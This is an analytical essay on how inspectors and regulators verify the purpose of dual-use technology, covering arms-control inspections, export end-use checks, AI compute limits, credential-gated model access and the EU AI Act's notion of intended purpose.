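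Such checks establish whether a site is doing what its declaration describes, but they are much weaker against a government that leaves things out. OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) describes 11 years of gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration. Inspectors could tell that the declaration was unreliable, but they could not establish the full extent of the program. After the Assad government fell, they visited undeclared sites and interviewed its former officials.

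The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar test. It bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors. Inspectors would also learn less from quantities, because someone with a small vial of bacteria can grow a large batch in days. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran an enormous secret weapons program, partly in officially civilian institutes. Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of these institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989.

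States have not yet agreed on a remedy. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that in August a working group was negotiating what future discussions of verification might cover. When the group met again on December 7, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the treaty has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

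Nuclear inspectors have a more exact method. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of the material:

missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock.

If the result is well above zero, someone has to explain it. The agency estimates that a first bomb needs roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

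Even a perfect balance shows only that the plutonium is still there. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states produce bomb-grade material if they allow the IAEA to verify that its use is peaceful. A government can therefore build up a stock under inspection and decide later what it is for. North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors can warn other states, ideally early enough for them to react before the material is in a weapon.

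This kind of accounting would work for AI chips, because a chip moved to a secret site would be missing from its old site. It would not work for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing would be missing.

### Visits to the buyer

Under export controls, a government asks the foreign buyer of a sensitive product to sign a statement of how they will use it, and may send an official to check after the sale. The US Commerce Department has recently carried out somewhat more than a thousand of these end-use checks a year, and the State Department, which licenses arms exports, does a few hundred. The Commerce Department alone receives tens of thousands of license applications a year, and many more goods leave the country without needing a license, so most buyers never get a visit.

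A visit to the promised factory can tell an official a lot about a machine tool, because she can see whether it is there and making turbine blades. At a data center, she can count the chips and compare serial numbers, which should expose a buyer who has resold them. But she can't see what the chips are computing, or whether a company in a third country is renting them over the internet.

A government can also refuse to allow a check on a buyer. China's government delayed or prevented many American checks for years. In October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that if a foreign government blocked a check for 60 days, the department would put the buyer on a list of unverified companies, and after another 60 days would consider much harsher restrictions. The department could then restrict a buyer because it had been unable to check them, even if it had no proof that the buyer had misused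 anything.

### Why states refuse inspections

In Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the main obstacle to arms control is that an inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to plan an attack. Their model has two states. State B can try to arm in secret, and state A can respond with an arms race or a war. Without inspections, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

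The right side is B's temptation to cheat. In each period, an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth G more to B than being caught and punished. The left side is what B stands to lose. S is the value that A and B together save by avoiding conflict and arming. B loses its share of S if A finds out, either because the weapon now exists or because A notices the attempt first, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future.

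Suppose δ is close to 1, λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The right side is about 4 and the left side is about 1 + 9τ, so A must have at least a one-in-three chance of noticing a failed attempt. If spies and satellites can't achieve that, the states need inspections, which raise τ. But A also learns from inspections where B's forces are and how weak they might be. If B would lose too much from A learning this, no level of inspection satisfies both states.

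Coe and Vaynman argue that after the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even though it had no banned weapons to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. Other governments took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Britain also resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. The three rivalries that Coe and Vaynman study, including the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

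A proof that reveals only one fact should ease this trade-off, because it raises τ while revealing little to A about B's forces. This may be the best argument for using privacy-preserving verification between rival states, at least for rules such as a compute limit. Such proofs help less with purpose, because the evidence that would settle a military model's purpose is largely plans and targets, which B wants to keep from A.

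Vaynman and Volpe explain why some dual-use technologies are harder to control than others. They ask how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely militaries and the civilian economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widely used, a close inspection reveals a great deal that has nothing to do with the treaty. They test this explanation on 24 technologies from the modern era.

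| | Technology with few other uses | Technology used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles after about 1970. States reached agreements with few difficulties | Warships and aircraft. States reached agreements but avoided or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | Nuclear and chemical technology. States accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, since the 1970s, space technology. States reached almost no agreements |

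Nuclear power is a fairly isolated industry, so inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about the host's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider security concern and saw some advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they weren't building a bomb. Verification was harder for anti-satellite weapons. When the superpowers discussed banning them in the late 1970s, the Soviet side kept asking to include the US Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it wasn't a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this.

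Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have both problems, and call the challenges of controlling it insurmountable. That seems too strong for AI in general, because sealed chips and cryptographic proofs could reduce how much an inspection reveals. But these tools don't make military use any easier to tell from civilian use, so their prediction may well hold for rules about purpose.

They suggest regulating what states do instead of what they have, since an attack on a power grid is easier to recognize than a model capable of one. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, gives a reason for caution about all such precedents: some arms agreements depend on both sides accepting rough equality, and a state that expects to win a lasting monopoly on advanced AI might see no reason to accept it.

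The same difficulty affects agreements to share AI. A state that sends another state chips or technical knowledge wants assurance that the recipient won't pass them on, let them be stolen or divert them to its military. Harack and colleagues rate such agreements as verifiable only if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. They think five years of hard work on verification would not change that rating.

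The sender can reduce the risk by keeping the chips at home and selling access over the internet. It can then cut off a customer it distrusts, but that may make the customer reluctant to let its hospitals or banks depend on the service. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about joint projects, in which states pool their resources in an institution whose work all of them can watch.

### Limits that ignore purpose

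One substitute for proof of purpose is a limit on what a model can do, or on how much computing anyone may use, that applies equally to hospitals and attackers. A verifier who enforces it learns little more than a number or a test result, so it reveals less private information than the other substitutes. But defenders lose the same tools as attackers, and the limit permits any harmful use that stays under it.

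A limit can also apply to the subject of a request. Scher and Thiergart observe that a rule against all requests about cybersecurity would be easier to enforce than one against requests that serve an attack. They propose that one state write a filter and another run it, and that the filter output only "permitted" or "not permitted". A multinational committee could then inspect the blocked requests.

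Scher and Thiergart think such a filter could miss many forbidden requests and still be useful, because a serious violation would take many requests and being caught making even one would have heavy consequences. If the filter catches only 5% of forbidden requests and its misses are independent, it will almost certainly catch at least one out of 200. That result is encouraging for a treaty between states that have really given up a whole subject, but few states would give up cybersecurity, since they need it to defend themselves.

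Inspectors could also test a declared purpose against quantities, as they do for chemicals, but the test is less useful for software. It could flag a security firm that says it checks software for ten clients but uses enough computing for a thousand. The chemical test works because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent, while a medical researcher needs grams. In software, the peaceful use is often the larger one. For example, a bank has to search for flaws in everything it runs, while a thief needs to find only one.

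### Checking who is asking

Biologists already show identification to enter a laboratory, and *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) applies the same idea to a model's answers. Safety filters usually have to infer a user's situation from what the user types, and an attacker can type anything. An employer's confirmation that the user works at a virology institute is harder to fake.

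A user might ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize, either for ordinary immunology or as a step toward making a virus that escapes the immune system. In Wybitul's scheme, the model starts to answer, and a classifier places the answer in a category such as advanced virology. The system then checks whether the user has the credential for that category and stops the answer if not. Everyday requests need no credential, and the system refuses clearly harmful requests regardless of who asks.

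Wybitul suggests starting with only two levels. Advanced biological engineering, chemical synthesis and advanced hacking would require an institutional email address and confirmation from the institution. Outside companies that already verify identities would do the checking. In borderline cases, the model would continue and the system would keep more detailed logs. To recognize the categories, Wybitul proposes building small specialist modules into the model, so that using the virology module, for example, would trigger the check. The design was theoretical at the time, but more recent work on removable modules makes it look more practical.

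The check can greatly reduce the share of attackers among the people admitted. If one applicant in 10,000 is an attacker, and the check admits 95% of honest applicants and 2% of attackers, then only about one in 475,000 of the people admitted is an attacker. But the check only establishes who someone is and where they work, which is evidence of their purpose, not proof. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory. He died before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the conclusion. If the FBI was right, the sender would have passed any check of this kind.

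Verifying users reduces their privacy considerably, because the provider can connect a person's name and employer with sensitive questions, and Wybitul's scheme keeps logs on verified users for audits. Cryptography can reduce this loss of privacy. An institute could issue a digital credential that lets a researcher prove in zero knowledge that she belongs to an approved institution, without revealing which one or who she is. The provider would still need a stable pseudonym for her to notice a suspicious pattern over months, and a detailed enough history under that pseudonym might identify her.

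Independent researchers, students and people in countries with few recognized institutions would have trouble getting credentials, a drawback Wybitul acknowledges. Unequal access is especially awkward in cybersecurity, where developers increasingly want to give defenders a head start through differential access. They would offer weaker hacking tools widely, restrict stronger ones to approved defenders, and reserve the most dangerous for a handful. A developer would consider how much other people depend on each applicant and whether the applicant can keep the tool safe.

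A large software supplier does well on these criteria, but a rural hospital or school district might not, even though ransomware gangs frequently attack such places and they could use the help. A trusted operator could keep the model, test the hospital's network and give the hospital only a list of flaws to fix. The hospital then doesn't need a credential for the dangerous tool, but it has to give the operator access to its network, and the operator has to confirm that the network belongs to the hospital.

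### Asking the people who know

Colleagues often know a developer's intentions. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible and think states could set up either in less than a year. A whistleblower would need a way to report that works even under heavy state surveillance, and protection afterwards, such as a guarantee of asylum. International inspectors would interview AI researchers in neutral places and promise them privacy and safety.

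Staff testimony can cover claims that no program can check, such as whether a company is taking a vaguely worded safety commitment seriously. An engineer can report hearing managers describe the model as a weapon. Of the substitutes, testimony comes closest to evidence of intent, and it doesn't require anyone to read customers' requests. It mainly reduces the privacy of staff, though the company also risks revealing trade secrets to an interviewer.

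If each person who knows of a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87% with 200 people and less than 10% with ten. A developer that replaces most of a team with AI agents removes most of the potential witnesses.

Fear and loyalty lower the odds further. Harack and colleagues think access to key staff is a workable way to confirm information when little is at stake, but that it is very hard to make credible in secretive settings. A government can choose which staff the inspectors meet, coach those staff beforehand and keep their families in the country.

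Witnesses can also lie or be wrong. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The US government used his story in its case for the 2003 invasion, and he later admitted that he had invented it. Pasechnik, by contrast, had described a real program. In both cases other governments needed independent evidence to know whether to believe him, so testimony is most useful as a guide to where inspectors should look.

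### Promises with penalties

A signed statement of purpose is weak evidence of the signer's real purpose, but it can add a legal penalty for lying. A buyer who signs an end-use statement for restricted chips and then resells them can face prosecution for the false statement as well as for the sale. AI providers could ask for similar statements from customers who want sensitive capabilities, such as a declaration that they will search for flaws only in software they own or have permission to test.

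Such a promise replaces a question about the customer's intentions with questions about contracts and ownership, which an investigator can answer. The customer also gives up little privacy at first, because nobody has to look at their requests until there is a reason for suspicion. An investigation after that may be as intrusive as any other.

Penalties have the same limits here as with random inspections of requests. A criminal using a shell company may lose only the account, and a foreign intelligence service may be beyond the reach of any court.

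The Commerce Department's 2022 policy suggests a useful addition. A provider could suspend access to the sensitive capability when a customer refuses to answer reasonable questions about an alert, without having to prove what the customer intended. This puts the burden of explaining the alert on the customer, who has the evidence. Honest customers would sometimes have to disclose confidential work to keep their access, and some would rather lose it. The rule would need a neutral reviewer, because a provider that can demand explanations at will can use them to learn about a competitor.

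### "Intended purpose" in EU law

Much of the regulation in the EU's AI Act depends on a system's purpose, but the Act largely avoids having to establish what anyone privately wants. It defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends according to the instructions, the sales material and statements, and the technical documentation, all of which a regulator can read. Software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, but the same ranking method is not high-risk when sold for sorting holiday photos.

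The definition makes it harder for a provider to avoid the stricter duties by leaving recruitment out of the manual, because a sales pitch to personnel departments also counts as evidence of purpose. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a customer changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, the customer takes on the provider's legal duties.

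This works reasonably well for products that do one thing. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and the Act defines such models by the wide range of tasks they can perform. Their developers must document the intended tasks and their acceptable use policy, but "writing, coding and answering questions" does not narrow the possible uses much. The Act's strictest duties depend on a model's capability rather than its purpose, with training compute as the first indicator.

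Purpose becomes legally relevant again when somebody builds a product on the model. A company that turns a chatbot into a recruitment tool and sells it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and its advertisements will show what the tool is for. A manager who pastes fifty résumés into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five is a harder case. She has arguably changed the system's purpose and taken on a provider's duties, probably without knowing it. She has no advertisements to check, and most of the evidence is in her conversation with the chatbot.

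The Act's research exemption depends more directly on purpose. It covers models and systems developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, so a regulator can disprove a claim of sole purpose by finding one paying customer. A separate exemption covers work done before a product reaches the market, whatever its aim, but excludes tests in real-world conditions.

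Neither exemption fits general-purpose models very well. A developer can train a model as research and later sell it, so its legal status changes on release even though its weights are the same. The Act's preamble also suggests that purely internal use need not count as putting a model on the market if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. At a company whose main business is building the next model, almost any internal use can be described as development, and an outsider would need the company's logs to challenge that description.
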